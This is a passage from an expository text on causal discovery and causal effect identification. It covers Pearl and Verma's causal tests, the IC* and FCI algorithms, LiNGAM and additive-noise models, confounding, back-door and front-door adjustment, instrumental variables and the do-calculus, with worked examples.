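The test for a potential cause shows that $Y$ does not cause $X$. If it did, $Z$ would be associated with $X$ as well as with $Y$, just as hay fever would be associated with colds if sneezing caused colds. $X$ may still cause $Y$, share a hidden cause with it, or both.

The test for a genuine cause also excludes the hidden cause. Since $Z$ is a potential cause of $X$, the connection between them ends in an arrow into $X$, whether $Z$ causes $X$ or a hidden variable causes both. If a hidden variable $H$ caused both $X$ and $Y$, there would be a path

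$$Z \to X \leftarrow H \to Y,$$

or the same path with $Z$ and $X$ connected through another hidden cause. In both cases $X$ is a collider. Conditioning on $X$ would open the path and make $Z$ and $Y$ dependent, but the test requires them to be independent. So there is no such $H$. An arrow from $Y$ to $X$ would also make $X$ a collider, so the same argument excludes it. Something must still account for the dependence between $X$ and $Y$ in every context, and the only remaining possibility is that $X$ causes $Y$.

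This result is stronger than showing that $X$ has some effect on $Y$, since it also rules out a hidden common cause of $X$ and $Y$. When such a cause exists, $Z$ fails the test, though analysts can sometimes still use $Z$ as an instrument to measure the effect.

Sneezing and itchy eyes are spuriously associated because pollen causes both, and the data can show this even if nobody has recorded the pollen. Pepper makes people sneeze but is unrelated to itching, so sneezing does not cause itching. Swimming in chlorinated water makes eyes itch but is unrelated to sneezing, so itching does not cause sneezing either, and the correlation must come from a common cause.

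Taken literally, the definition of spurious association is too broad. If $X$ affects $Y$ only through a recorded variable $M$, conditioning on $M$ can make $Z_1$ independent of $Y$, and the definition can then classify a real cause as spurious. Requiring $X$ and $Y$ to remain dependent given $S_1$ and given $S_2$ prevents this.

A potential cause that fails the test for a genuine cause is not necessarily spurious, because both classifications depend on suitable extra variables. Without those variables, we can't tell whether it is genuine or spurious.

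### Using time order

If we know that $X$ came before $Y$, we can rule out $Y$ as a cause of $X$, and the tests need fewer variables. $X$ is then a potential cause of $Y$ if the two are dependent in every context. $X$ is a genuine cause of $Y$ if there is a variable $Z$ and a context $S$, both earlier than $X$, such that $Z$ and $Y$ are dependent given $S$ but independent given $S$ and $X$. The association is spurious if $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given some context $S$, and some variable $Z$ is dependent on $X$ but independent of $Y$ given the same $S$.

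In the sneezing example, if we know that colds start before the sneezing, we don't need to observe hay fever. If we know that the sneezing came before the itchy eyes, observing pepper is enough, and we don't need swimming.

$Z$ and $S$ must come before $X$ because conditioning on an effect of $X$ could open or block paths. The times must be when the events happened, not when they were recorded. A doctor may record a cold only after the patient complains of sneezing, so the records would put the two in the wrong order.

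### The IC algorithm with hidden variables

An algorithm cannot check every latent structure, because there are infinitely many. Pearl and Verma rely on a theorem that each latent structure has a simpler counterpart with the same independences among the recorded variables, in which every hidden variable is a common cause of exactly two recorded ones. An algorithm can therefore represent each hidden variable as a double-headed arrow.

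Their algorithm for fully recorded systems, IC ("inductive causation"), recovers the same information as PC. The version for hidden variables, IC\*, works as follows.

1. Link every pair of variables that no context makes independent.
2. Add arrowheads at each unshielded collider, using the same test as PC.
3. Wherever $a$ and $b$ have no link but share a neighbour $c$, and the link from $a$ has an arrowhead at $c$ while the link from $b$ does not, turn the link between $c$ and $b$ into an arrow from $c$ to $b$ and mark it with an asterisk.
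4. If a chain of marked arrows leads from $a$ to $b$ and the two also have a direct link, add an arrowhead at $b$ on that link, since a cause running the other way would create a cycle.

The algorithm repeats the last two steps until they change nothing. *Pearls of Causality #8* (2021) lists the four kinds of link that can result.

| Link | What it means |
|---|---|
| $a \xrightarrow{*} b$ | $a$ causes $b$ |
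| $a \to b$ | $a$ causes $b$, or a hidden variable causes both |
| $a \leftrightarrow b$ | A hidden variable causes both |
| $a - b$ | $a$ causes $b$, $b$ causes $a$, or a hidden variable causes both |

An unmarked arrow can also stand for an effect and a hidden common cause together.

On the sneezing data, the first step leaves a link between sneezing and each of the other three variables. Colds and hay fever are independent without conditioning on sneezing, so the second step adds arrowheads into sneezing on both of their links. Colds and wiping have no link, and sneezing was in the context that separated them, so the third step draws a marked arrow from sneezing to wiping. The other two arrows stay unmarked. On the itchy-eyes data, the second step adds arrowheads at both ends of the link between sneezing and itching.

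In an early version of the theory, Pearl and Verma claimed that a chain of arrows from $X$ to $Y$ proves influence whenever each variable that an arrow leaves also has an arrowhead pointing into it. Spirtes (2013) showed that this claim is too strong in *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables*, which first appeared in 1991. In his counterexample, which has one hidden variable, the output has an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ and another into $X$, although $X$ does not affect $Y$. He also proved that for a single arrow the inference is safe if no third variable has links to both $X$ and $Y$. The marking rule in IC\* avoids the error differently, by requiring a variable that points into $c$ and has no link to $b$.

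### What FCI adds

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) replaces the exhaustive search of IC\* with one that starts, like PC, from small sets of neighbouring variables. When some variables are hidden, conditioning on neighbours is not always enough to separate a pair. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) gives an example with six recorded and two hidden variables, where FCI separates one pair only in a later search over a wider set. This extra search makes FCI slow on large graphs, so the paper also proposes a faster variant. The variant's causal conclusions are still correct, but it can leave in links that FCI would remove.

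FCI also allows for selection, such as when a website publishes only some of the answers it receives. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) treats the data as a selected part of a larger population and applies the Markov condition to the whole population.

FCI puts a separate mark at each end of a link. An arrowhead at $Y$ on the link with $X$ means that $Y$ does not affect $X$. Without selection, a plain end at $X$ means that $X$ affects $Y$. A circle means that the independences do not determine which mark belongs there. The original rules found every arrowhead that the independences determine, but not every plain end. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) credits six later rules with completing the set. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that completeness means that, given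 perfect independence tests and faithfulness, FCI fixes all the marks that every equivalent graph shares, and no others.

With all five variables in the previous section's sprinkler graph recorded, IC\* finds that wetness causes slipperiness, but leaves open whether rain causes wetness or only shares a hidden cause with it. The later rules let FCI conclude that rain does affect wetness. If it did not, rain would have to affect the season, because the tests show that rain is not a collider between the season and wetness. By the same reasoning, the season would affect the sprinkler, and the sprinkler would affect wetness. Rain would then affect wetness through the season and the sprinkler, which is a contradiction.

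Even with FCI's arrow from rain to wetness, rain might affect wetness only by changing the season, absurd as that is, and a hidden variable might also cause both rain and wetness. If we know that rain does not change the season, we can rule out both possibilities. If nobody had recorded the season, FCI would have returned circles at both ends of every remaining link, even the one between wetness and slipperiness.

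### Constraints beyond independence

Hidden variables can also leave traces in the data that no independence test detects. Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, in *Testing Edges by Truncations* (2009), discuss the graph $X \to W \to Z \to Y$ with a hidden common cause of $W$ and $Y$. No context separates $X$ from $Y$. If we condition on neither $W$ nor $Z$, the chain connects them, and if we condition on either one, we open the path through the hidden cause. FCI therefore keeps a link between $X$ and $Y$. But Verma and Pearl had noticed in 1990 that in this graph the sum

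$$\sum_w P(y \mid z, w, x)\,P(w \mid x)$$

does not vary with $x$. The sum is the probability of $y$ given $x$ after an intervention sets $Z$ to $z$. Such an intervention removes the arrow from $W$ to $Z$ and leaves $X$ and $Y$ independent. If the sum does vary with $x$ in the data, some further connection between $X$ and $Y$ must exist, such as a direct arrow. If it does not vary, a form of faithfulness that also covers interventions implies that there is none. Such Verma constraints can therefore distinguish graphs that FCI cannot, but the analyst must already know enough of the graph to calculate the effect of the intervention. Shpitser and colleagues also show that some independences after an intervention hold automatically, whatever the data, and so test nothing.

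### Is Occam's razor evidence about nature?

Preferring minimal structures is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it supports a claim about nature only if more complicated structures seldom produce data that a simple one would generate. In the repaired dust explanation, wiping has to respond to colds, hay fever and dust exactly as if sneezing had triggered it, because nearly any other response would leave colds correlated with wiping among sneezers. The preference therefore depends on the same argument as faithfulness, that exact coincidences are improbable, and has the same exceptions. Pearl notes that Bayesian methods implicitly contain a similar preference. A structure that could have generated many kinds of data spreads its probability over all of them, so it usually assigns less to the data observed.

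The test for a genuine cause can give the wrong result in the sneezing example. Colds and hay fever irritate the nose, and irritation may cause sneezing and wiping separately. If people sneezed exactly when their noses were irritated, a record of sneezing would be a perfect record of irritation. Both observed independences would hold, and sneezing would pass the test even if it had no effect on wiping.

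If a recorded variable tracks a hidden cause imperfectly, the test can still detect that something is missing. Suppose that 80% of people with colds and 10% of those without have irritated noses. Of those with irritation, 95% sneeze and all wipe their noses, while nobody without irritation does either. Among people who do not sneeze, about 17% of those with colds wipe their noses, against less than 1% of those without. Colds would still predict wiping given sneezing, so sneezing would correctly fail the test for a cause of wiping. A correlate is most likely to pass as a cause when it closely tracks the hidden variable, because the remaining dependence is then small and easy to miss in limited data.

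The conclusion also depends on how one measures simplicity. *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2018) judges a structure by how simple its hidden variable has to be. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent given some hidden variable with few states, the method attributes their correlation to that variable alone. When $X$ also affects $Y$ directly, a hidden variable with fewer states than either of them almost never accounts for their joint distribution. The method can give an answer from two recorded variables, where Pearl and Verma's criterion gives none. But it assumes that real hidden causes are simple, and something like social class may have many relevant states.

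Both versions of the razor assume that dependence has a causal explanation. Papineau discusses Venice's water levels and London's bread prices, which correlate because both have risen since about 1800, although no causal connection between them is plausible. Quantum physics raises a deeper problem. Experiments on entangled particles have found correlations that violate limits known as Bell inequalities, and *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* concludes that causal explanations of these violations require fine-tuned parameters. Occam's razor gives no good reason to accept such explanations.

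### How often the extra variables exist

A more common obstacle with everyday data is that the required variables are missing. Papineau cites a proof that, when all common causes are recorded but the correlations do not determine the causal order, further possible correlations would determine it. He adds that these further correlations may not actually exist.

Papineau shows that if every quantity did have its own independent source of variation, causation could be defined by correlations alone. $A$ would cause $B$ exactly when the two correlate, everything that correlates with $A$ also correlates with $B$, and something that correlates with $B$ does not correlate with $A$. On this definition, sneezing does not cause itchy eyes, because pepper correlates with sneezing but not with itching. Papineau rejects the definition as an account of what causation is, partly because of cases like the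 Venetian one. It would also be hard to apply, because an analyst can check only recorded variables. Someone who recorded swimming but not pepper would find nothing that correlates with sneezing but not with itching, and would wrongly conclude that sneezing makes eyes itch. Pearl and Verma's more cautious test would leave the question open given the same records.

There is no general figure for how often suitable variables exist, but the definitions imply that they will be scarce in some settings. To show that $X$ is a genuine cause of $Y$, an analyst needs a $Z$ that is related to $Y$ only through $X$ once the context is held fixed. In a study of income, education and health, for example, almost any candidate for $Z$ may affect the outcome by several routes or share a hidden cause with it. If no two recorded variables are independent in any context, IC\* and FCI link every pair and return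 no arrowheads.

Recording variables that are of no interest in themselves can help analysts tell genuine causes from spurious associations. A researcher studying sneezing and itchy eyes would have little reason to ask about pepper or swimming, but without those variables the algorithms could not attribute the correlation between the two symptoms to a hidden common cause.

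## Finding causal direction from the form of mechanisms and noise

If the only data are on two correlated variables, independence tests cannot identify which is the cause. Other methods use how one variable depends on the other and how the noise, or unexplained part, is distributed. These methods need assumptions, because without them any data on two variables fit both directions equally well, even if there is no hidden common cause.

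### A model in each direction

In the earlier example, half of the answers are long, and 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones get a high mark. We can generate such data with length as the cause by flipping a fair coin to decide the length and drawing a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1. A long answer gets a high mark if $U$ is below 0.7, and a short one if $U$ is below 0.4.

To generate them with the mark as the cause, make the mark high with probability 0.55 and draw another such number $V$. Make the answer long if $V$ is below 7/11 when the mark is high, or below 1/3 when it is low. Both procedures produce the same table:

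| | High mark | Low mark |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 35% | 15% |
| Short answer | 20% | 30% |

An intervention that makes every answer long raises the share of high marks to 70% under the first procedure and leaves it at 55% under the second.

The same construction works for any joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. Draw $X$ from its own distribution, draw $U$ independently, and set

$$Y = f(X, U), \qquad f(x,u) = \text{the smallest } y \text{ with } P(Y \le y \mid X = x) \ge u.$$

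Swapping the roles of $X$ and $Y$ gives a model $X = g(Y, V)$ that fits equally well. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, prove more generally that every graph that satisfies the Markov condition for a distribution has structural equations that generate that distribution.

To find the causal direction, an analyst has to restrict the equations, which otherwise let the noise act differently at each value of the cause. A common restriction is additive noise, $Y = f(X) + N$, with $N$ independent of $X$.

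### Linear effects and non-Gaussian noise

Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, assume that effects are linear, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the noise does not follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Their model is known as LiNGAM. With two variables centred on zero, it is

$$X = \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = bX + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad b \neq 0,$$

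where the noise terms are independent and have variances $v_X$ and $v_Y$. An analyst who doesn't know the direction can regress each variable on the other and check whether the residual, the part that the regression leaves unexplained, is independent of the predictor.

Regressing $Y$ on $X$ gives the slope $b$ and the residual $\varepsilon_Y$, which is independent of $X$. Regressing $X$ on $Y$ gives a slope $a$ and a residual $R$, which Ni calculates as

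$$a = \frac{b v_X}{b^2 v_X + v_Y}, \qquad R = X - aY = (1 - ab)\,\varepsilon_X - a\,\varepsilon_Y.$$

Since $Y = b\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$, both noise terms appear in $Y$ and in $R$, and none of the four coefficients is zero. $Y$ and $R$ are nevertheless uncorrelated, because the two contributions to their covariance cancel:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y, R) = b(1-ab)\,v_X - a\,v_Y = 0.$$

A correlation test therefore can't identify the direction here, but an independence test sometimes can. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if two linear combinations of independent variables are independent, every variable with a nonzero coefficient in both is Gaussian. So $Y$ and $R$ can be independent only if both noise terms are Gaussian. In that case they are independent, since uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables always are, and the direction stays undetermined. If at least one noise term is non-Gaussian,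 only the true direction leaves an independent residual. Trying another backward slope doesn't help, because the residual would then correlate with $Y$.

Suppose $b = 1$ and both noise terms are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The forward residual $Y - X$ is spread evenly over the same range for every value of $X$. The backward slope is 1/2. When $Y$ is 0, the backward residual can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but when $Y$ is close to 2, both noise terms must be close to 1 and the residual is close to 0.

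A backward model of these data still exists, and it isn't even complicated:

$$X = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}|Y|\right)V,$$

with $V$ spread evenly between −1 and 1 and independent of $Y$. LiNGAM excludes it only because the size of the noise depends on $Y$. Ni cites results that identify the direction in some models where the noise may vary in size with the cause, but in this example such models fit both ways. The conclusion that $X$ causes $Y$ is therefore only as good as the reason for believing that the noise has a constant size.

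With more variables, one method finds a variable that is independent of the residuals left when the others are regressed on it, and places it first in the causal order. The method then removes that variable's contribution and repeats the search. In the chain $X \to Y \to W$, this recovers both arrows and so the effect $bc$ of $X$ on $W$, whereas independence tests leave open whether the effect is $bc$ or zero. LiNGAM also does not need faithfulness. In its place, the main theorem as stated by Peters and colleagues requires only that every direct effect is nonzero, so LiNGAM recovers the triangle of cancelling effects that the PC algorithm wrongly identifies as a collider.

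Non-Gaussian data are not enough for LiNGAM to identify causal direction. The table of lengths and marks is far from Gaussian, but it does not fit the model. If high marks are scored as 1 and low marks as 0, subtracting the average for each length leaves 0.3 or −0.7 for long answers and 0.6 or −0.4 for short ones. The remainder therefore depends on length, which LiNGAM does not allow. Regressing length on marks fails in the same way.

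### Nonlinear effects

*Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) extended the approach to curved relations. The causal direction can be identifiable from a curved relation even when all the noise is Gaussian. Suppose $Y = X^2 + N$ with little noise. When $Y$ is near 4, $X$ is near 2 or −2, but when $Y$ is near 0, so is $X$. No function of $Y$ predicts $X$ with a residual that has the same distribution in both cases.

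Peters and colleagues show that if $X$ and $N$ are both Gaussian, an additive-noise model can fit backwards only when $f$ is linear. Other exceptions involve special combinations of $f$ and the distributions of $X$ and $N$. For a given $f$ and noise distribution, under mild conditions, the distributions of $X$ that allow a backward model all lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all continuous distributions is infinite-dimensional. As with faithfulness, this makes exceptions unlikely only if nothing in the system favours them.

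The assumption of additive noise can also fail because of what the analyst has recorded. If $X$ affects $M$ and $M$ affects $Y$, both with additive noise, then

$$Y = h\big(f(X) + N_M\big) + N_Y.$$

When $h$ is nonlinear, the noise in $M$ no longer adds to a function of $X$, so an analyst who has not recorded $M$ may find that an additive-noise model fits in neither direction.

The measurement scale also matters. Converting income from pounds to dollars leaves additive noise additive, but noise that adds to the logarithm of income multiplies income itself. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2008), in *Distinguishing Causes from Effects using Nonlinear Acyclic Causal Models*, allow for this with the model $Y = g(f(X) + N)$, in which an unknown function $g$ transforms the sum of $f(X)$ and the noise $N$.

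### Equal noise variances

Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, keep linear effects and Gaussian noise but assume that every noise term has the same variance $\sigma^2$. In the chain $X \to Y \to W$, the variances are then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \sigma^2, \quad \mathrm{Var}(Y) = (1 + b^2)\,\sigma^2, \quad \mathrm{Var}(W) = \big(1 + c^2(1 + b^2)\big)\,\sigma^2.$$

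$X$ has the smallest variance, so it comes first. Once the analyst removes its contribution, the same comparison puts $Y$ before $W$. This method does not require faithfulness. In 100 simulated datasets with cancelling effects, it found the true graph every time, while PC always returned the wrong collider.

Its weakness is that variances depend on units. Let $b = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so that $X$ has variance 1 and $Y$ has variance 2. If $Y is recorded in units twice as large, its values halve and its variance falls to 0.5. $Y$ then appears to cause $X$, and the data no longer contradict this, because the model $X = Y + N$ fits them perfectly with a variance of 0.5 for both $Y$ and $N$.

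Peters and Bühlmann regard equal noise variances as natural for variables from a similar domain, such as the same quantity measured at several places. For other variables, there is rarely a reason to expect them. Rescaling every variable to variance one does not help, because it removes the differences in the variables' variances that the method uses. Some algorithms depend on these differences without being designed to. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that variance tends to increase along the causal order in commonly simulated data, and that several successful algorithms failed once the data were rescaled.

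### What a hidden common cause changes

For answers and ratings, the direction is not in doubt, only how much of the correlation comes from a hidden common cause such as the writer's care. Let $H$ be a hidden variable with variance one:

$$X = \lambda_X H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = bX + \lambda_Y H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is then $b\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \lambda_X \lambda_Y$. If $H$ and the noise terms are all Gaussian, we can learn only the means, the variances and this covariance from the data. The following three models all give $X$ and $Y$ a variance of one and a correlation of 0.5.

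| Effect $b$ of $X$ on $Y$ | $\lambda_X$ | $\lambda_Y$ | Variance of $\varepsilon_X$ | Variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Any value of $b$ fits these data with a suitable confounder. Measuring an effect of $Y$ may not help. Ni adds $W = cY + \varepsilon_W$ and points out that $X$ and $W$ are still independent given $Y$, so the independences are the same as in an unconfounded chain.

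With non-Gaussian noise, the analyst at least gets a warning of confounding. Confounding shifts the slope of $Y$ on $X$ away from $b$, which leaves some of $\varepsilon_X$ in the residual. Since $X$ also contains $\varepsilon_X$, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that $X$ and the residual are dependent. In the backward regression, the residual and the regressor are generally dependent too. But a curved relation can also produce dependence in both directions, so the analyst learns only that some assumption is wrong.

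### Recovering effects despite confounding

Non-Gaussian noise can also narrow down the effect, a possibility that Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen (2006), in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, explored early on. Substituting the equation for $X$ into the one for $Y$ gives

$$Y = (b\lambda_X + \lambda_Y)\,H + b\,\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

If $H$ and both noise terms are non-Gaussian, techniques for separating mixed signals can estimate the ratio of a source's effect on $Y$ to its effect on $X$, which is $b$ for $\varepsilon_X$ and $b + \lambda_Y/\lambda_X$ for $H$. The data don't show which ratio belongs to which source, so two values of the effect of $X$ on $Y$ remain possible. With $b = 0.5$ and $\lambda_X = \lambda_Y$, they are 0.5 and 1.5. This is far better than the Gaussian case, but the analyst must know that there is only one confounder. *Causal Discovery for Linear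 DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* (2025) explains that a recent method for counting confounders can miscount them when they influence one another. Such cases have measure zero among the models the method covers, but hidden causes that affect one another are not unusual.

The direction is easier to determine than the size of the effect. If $X$ causes $Y$, $\varepsilon_Y$ affects only $Y$, while all the other sources normally affect both variables. If $Y$ caused $X$, some source would affect only $X$. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) assumes that each confounder has a nonzero total effect on both variables. Without that assumption, a confounder's direct effect on $Y$ could cancel its effect through $X$. The confounder would then have a nonzero total effect only on $X$, and the asymmetry would disappear.

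An additional variable can help determine the size of the effect. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) uses a single proxy, a recorded variable that the confounder also affects. The method allows the proxy to influence $X$ and relies on statistics such as skewness, which contain information that variances and covariances lack.

Jin, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders*, assume instead that the confounders are Gaussian and the other noise is not. Only $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are then non-Gaussian, so the ambiguity between $\varepsilon_X$ and $H$ disappears and the effect is unique. They prove this for systems with more recorded variables than confounders, and allow stable feedback loops as long as no two loops share a variable. They justify Gaussian confounders by the central limit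 theorem, arguing that a confounder combines many unmeasured factors. But the noise in each variable usually does too, so the same argument would make that noise Gaussian. A confounder may also be a single factor, such as whether an answer's topic is popular.

With many recorded variables, Gaussian noise is less of an obstacle. Yu and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders*, work with the inverse of the covariance matrix, which splits into two parts:

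$$\Sigma^{-1} = S + L.$$

$S$ comes from effects among the recorded variables and is mostly zeros if there are few arrows. $L$ comes from the confounders, and its rank is at most their number. If a few confounders each affect many variables, their influence forms a broad pattern that an algorithm can separate from the isolated entries in $S$, though not when there are only two variables.

The separation requires technical conditions that keep the two parts from resembling each other. To find the direction of the arrows, Yu and Honorio also assume that the smallest diagonal entry of $S$ always belongs to a variable with no effects on the others. Equal noise variances guarantee this, but a change of units can make it false. Their simulations favoured both the separation and this assumption, since each direct effect of a confounder was a quarter the size of an effect between recorded variables,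 and the noise standard deviations were all between 0.08 and 0.12.

Collecting data in several domains, such as different populations, can also deal with Gaussian confounding. Suppose that the variance of $\varepsilon_X$ is larger by $\Delta$ in a second domain and nothing else differs. Then the variance of $X$ is larger by $\Delta$ and its covariance with $Y$ is larger by $b\Delta$. The ratio of the second difference to the first is $b$, however strong the confounding. To use this calculation, an analyst has to know that the confounding and the effects are the same in both domains.

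Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, develop a more general approach that combines each variable's own noise and the influence of hidden causes on it into a single noise term. The noise terms of different variables may therefore be dependent. The effects among recorded variables must be the same in every domain, while the noise distribution must vary enough across domains to identify the separate terms. All the direct effects can then be identified without assuming non-Gaussian noise or faithfulness.

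The amount of variation needed depends on the analyst's other assumptions. In one setting, two domains suffice if the noise variances change by a different factor for each variable. But this setting assumes that the noise terms are independent within each domain, so the only hidden common cause is the domain itself. Other settings allow confounding within a domain and require more varied changes.

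Identifying which variables share a hidden cause requires a further assumption. Suppose two hidden causes $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and they contribute $U_1 + U_2$ to one variable and $U_1 - U_2$ to another. The two contributions are then independent, so Xu and colleagues' method would miss the confounding, though it would still recover the direct effects.

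## Computing an effect when the graph is known

The methods described so far are for finding the causal graph. Calculating the effect of an intervention is a separate task that starts from a graph, which may come from those methods, from experiments or from knowledge of the subject. Bareinboim (2025) describes a procedure that takes a causal question, a model that encodes assumptions, and data, and determines whether the assumptions and data are enough to compute the answer. Even a correct graph may not be enough, because some of the common causes in it may be hidden.

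Pearl calls an effect identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same observed distribution also give the same value for the effect. When the graph is the only assumption, an identifiable effect has a formula in terms of observed probabilities, and the formula holds for any form of the equations and any distribution of the noise.

### Adjusting for common causes

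Suppose half of the questions on a website are easy. Of the answers to easy questions, 80% are long, against 20% of the answers to hard ones. Raters approve 90% of answers to easy questions and 30% of answers to hard ones, whatever their length. Easy questions then account for 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones, so the approval rates are

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{long}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78,$$

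$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{short}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42.$$

To find out what would happen if every answer were long, the analyst weights easy and hard questions by their shares of all questions:

$$P(\text{approve} \mid do(\text{long})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

The calculation for short answers is identical, so length has no effect and difficulty accounts for the whole 36-point gap.

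A back-door path from $X$ to $Y$ is a path that starts with an arrow into $X$, such as length ← difficulty → approval. A set of recorded variables $S$ satisfies the back-door criterion if

- no variable in $S$ is a direct or indirect effect of $X$;
- $S$ blocks every back-door path from $X$ to $Y$.

The effect is then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_s P(y \mid x, s)\,P(s).$$

Back-door paths carry correlation that does not come from the effect of $X$, so blocking them leaves only the effect. The formula also requires both long and short answers at each level of difficulty. The lawyers' first round of comparisons nearly failed this requirement because the better answer was nearly always the longer one.

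The analyst doesn't have to record the confounder itself. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe a disease to which some patients have a natural, unrecorded resistance. Nearly all resistant patients have hypertension and no others do, and doctors give a drug mainly to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients but harms the rest. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. If everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Adjusting for hypertension gives these last two figures correctly, because hypertension blocks the only back-door path:

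drug ← hypertension ← resistance → survival

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Suppose a website features some questions, and featured questions attract longer answers and higher ratings. Being featured is then a confounder. But suppose also that experienced askers and popular topics are more likely to be featured, that experienced askers get longer answers, and that popular topics get higher ratings. Featuring is now a collider as well, and adjusting for it alone opens the path

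length ← asker's experience → featured ← popularity → rating

The analyst has to adjust for experience or popularity too. Pearl uses a graph of this shape to warn against the common practice of adjusting for every available variable that precedes the treatment. If every variable in the graph is observed, adjusting for the direct causes of $X$ is always sufficient, so every effect is identifiable.

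### Using the route from cause to effect

When a confounder is hidden and no recorded variable blocks its path, an analyst can sometimes use a variable between the cause and the outcome. Suppose careful writers write longer and better answers, but nobody records their care. Readers don't mind length in itself. However, the website hides 90% of long answers and 10% of short ones behind a "read more" button, choosing at random within each group, and this puts readers off. The graph is length → hidden text → mark, with care as an unrecorded cause of both length and mark. Half of the answers are long, and the records show these shares of high marks:

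| | Behind the button | Fully visible |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 52% | 72% |
| Short answers | 28% | 48% |

Overall, 54% of long answers and 46% of short ones get a high mark. The analyst can find the effect of length in three steps.

1. Length affects whether an answer goes behind the button, and no open back-door path connects the two, so the observed 90% and 10% are the effects of making answers long or short.
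2. The button's effect on marks has one back-door path, which runs through length and care. Adjusting for length blocks it. With half of the answers long, the share of high marks would be 40% if every answer were behind the button and 60% if none were.
3. Making every answer long would therefore give 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42% high marks, and making every answer short would give 58%.

Long answers do better in the records, yet lengthening every answer would lower the marks. With $M$ for the intermediate variable, the general front-door formula is

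$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x').$$

The inner sum is the adjustment in the second step, and $x'$ runs over the lengths that answers had in the records.

The formula requires that $X$ affect $Y$ only through $M$ and that $M$ share no hidden cause with either. The button may meet the second condition because software controls it. The number of points an answer covers would be a poor choice of $M$, because a careful writer may cover more in the same space. If readers also disliked length itself, the formula would miss that part of the effect.

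### Instrumental variables

Another option is to find something that changes the cause and has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a website limits answers to 200 words but exempts a random half of its writers. Let $Z$ be 1 for exempt writers and 0 for the others, let $X$ be an answer's length and $Y$ its rating, and suppose that

$$Y = \beta X + U_Y.$$

$U_Y$ includes the writer's care, so it may correlate with $X$. $Z$ is an instrument if

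- it affects $X$;
- it affects $Y$ only through $X$;
- it is independent of the background causes of $X$ and $Y$, which randomisation ensures.

Taking the covariance of both sides with $Z$ gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z, Y) = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z, X) + \mathrm{Cov}(Z, U_Y).$$

The last term is zero, so

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, X)}.$$

If exempt writers' answers are 80 words longer on average and get ratings 0.4 points higher, each extra 100 words adds half a point to the rating. This calculation works no matter how strongly a writer's care affects both length and rating, whereas Pearl and Verma's test for a genuine cause fails when there is a confounder.

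The second condition is often the doubtful one. A message asking randomly chosen writers for more detail would make their answers longer, but it might also improve the content, and the ratio would then include the effect of better content as well as the effect of length.

Pearl explains that the data cannot confirm the conditions but can sometimes refute them. Suppose 70% of writers without the exemption wrote short answers that got low marks, while 50% of exempt writers wrote short answers that got high marks. Both groups are random samples of the same writers, and the two percentages add up to 120%, so at least 20% of writers would write a short answer either way but get a low mark without the exemption and a high mark with it. The exemption must affect these writers' marks other than through length. If $Z$ is an instrument, then for any value of $X$, the share of one group with that value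 and a low mark, plus the share of the other group with that value and a high mark, cannot exceed 100%.

### The do-calculus

The back-door and front-door formulas both follow from the do-calculus, three general rules that Pearl published in 1995. Each rule permits a change to an expression if certain variables are d-separated in an altered graph. The aim is to reach an expression with no $do$, which can be estimated from observational data. Here, $G_{\overline{X}}$ is the graph without the arrows into $X$, and $G_{\underline{Z}}$ is the graph without the arrows out of $Z$. Each letter can stand for several variables.

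**Rule 1: dropping an observation.** After an intervention on $X$, observing $Z$ adds nothing to a prediction of $Y$ if the altered graph separates them:

$$P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}}.$$

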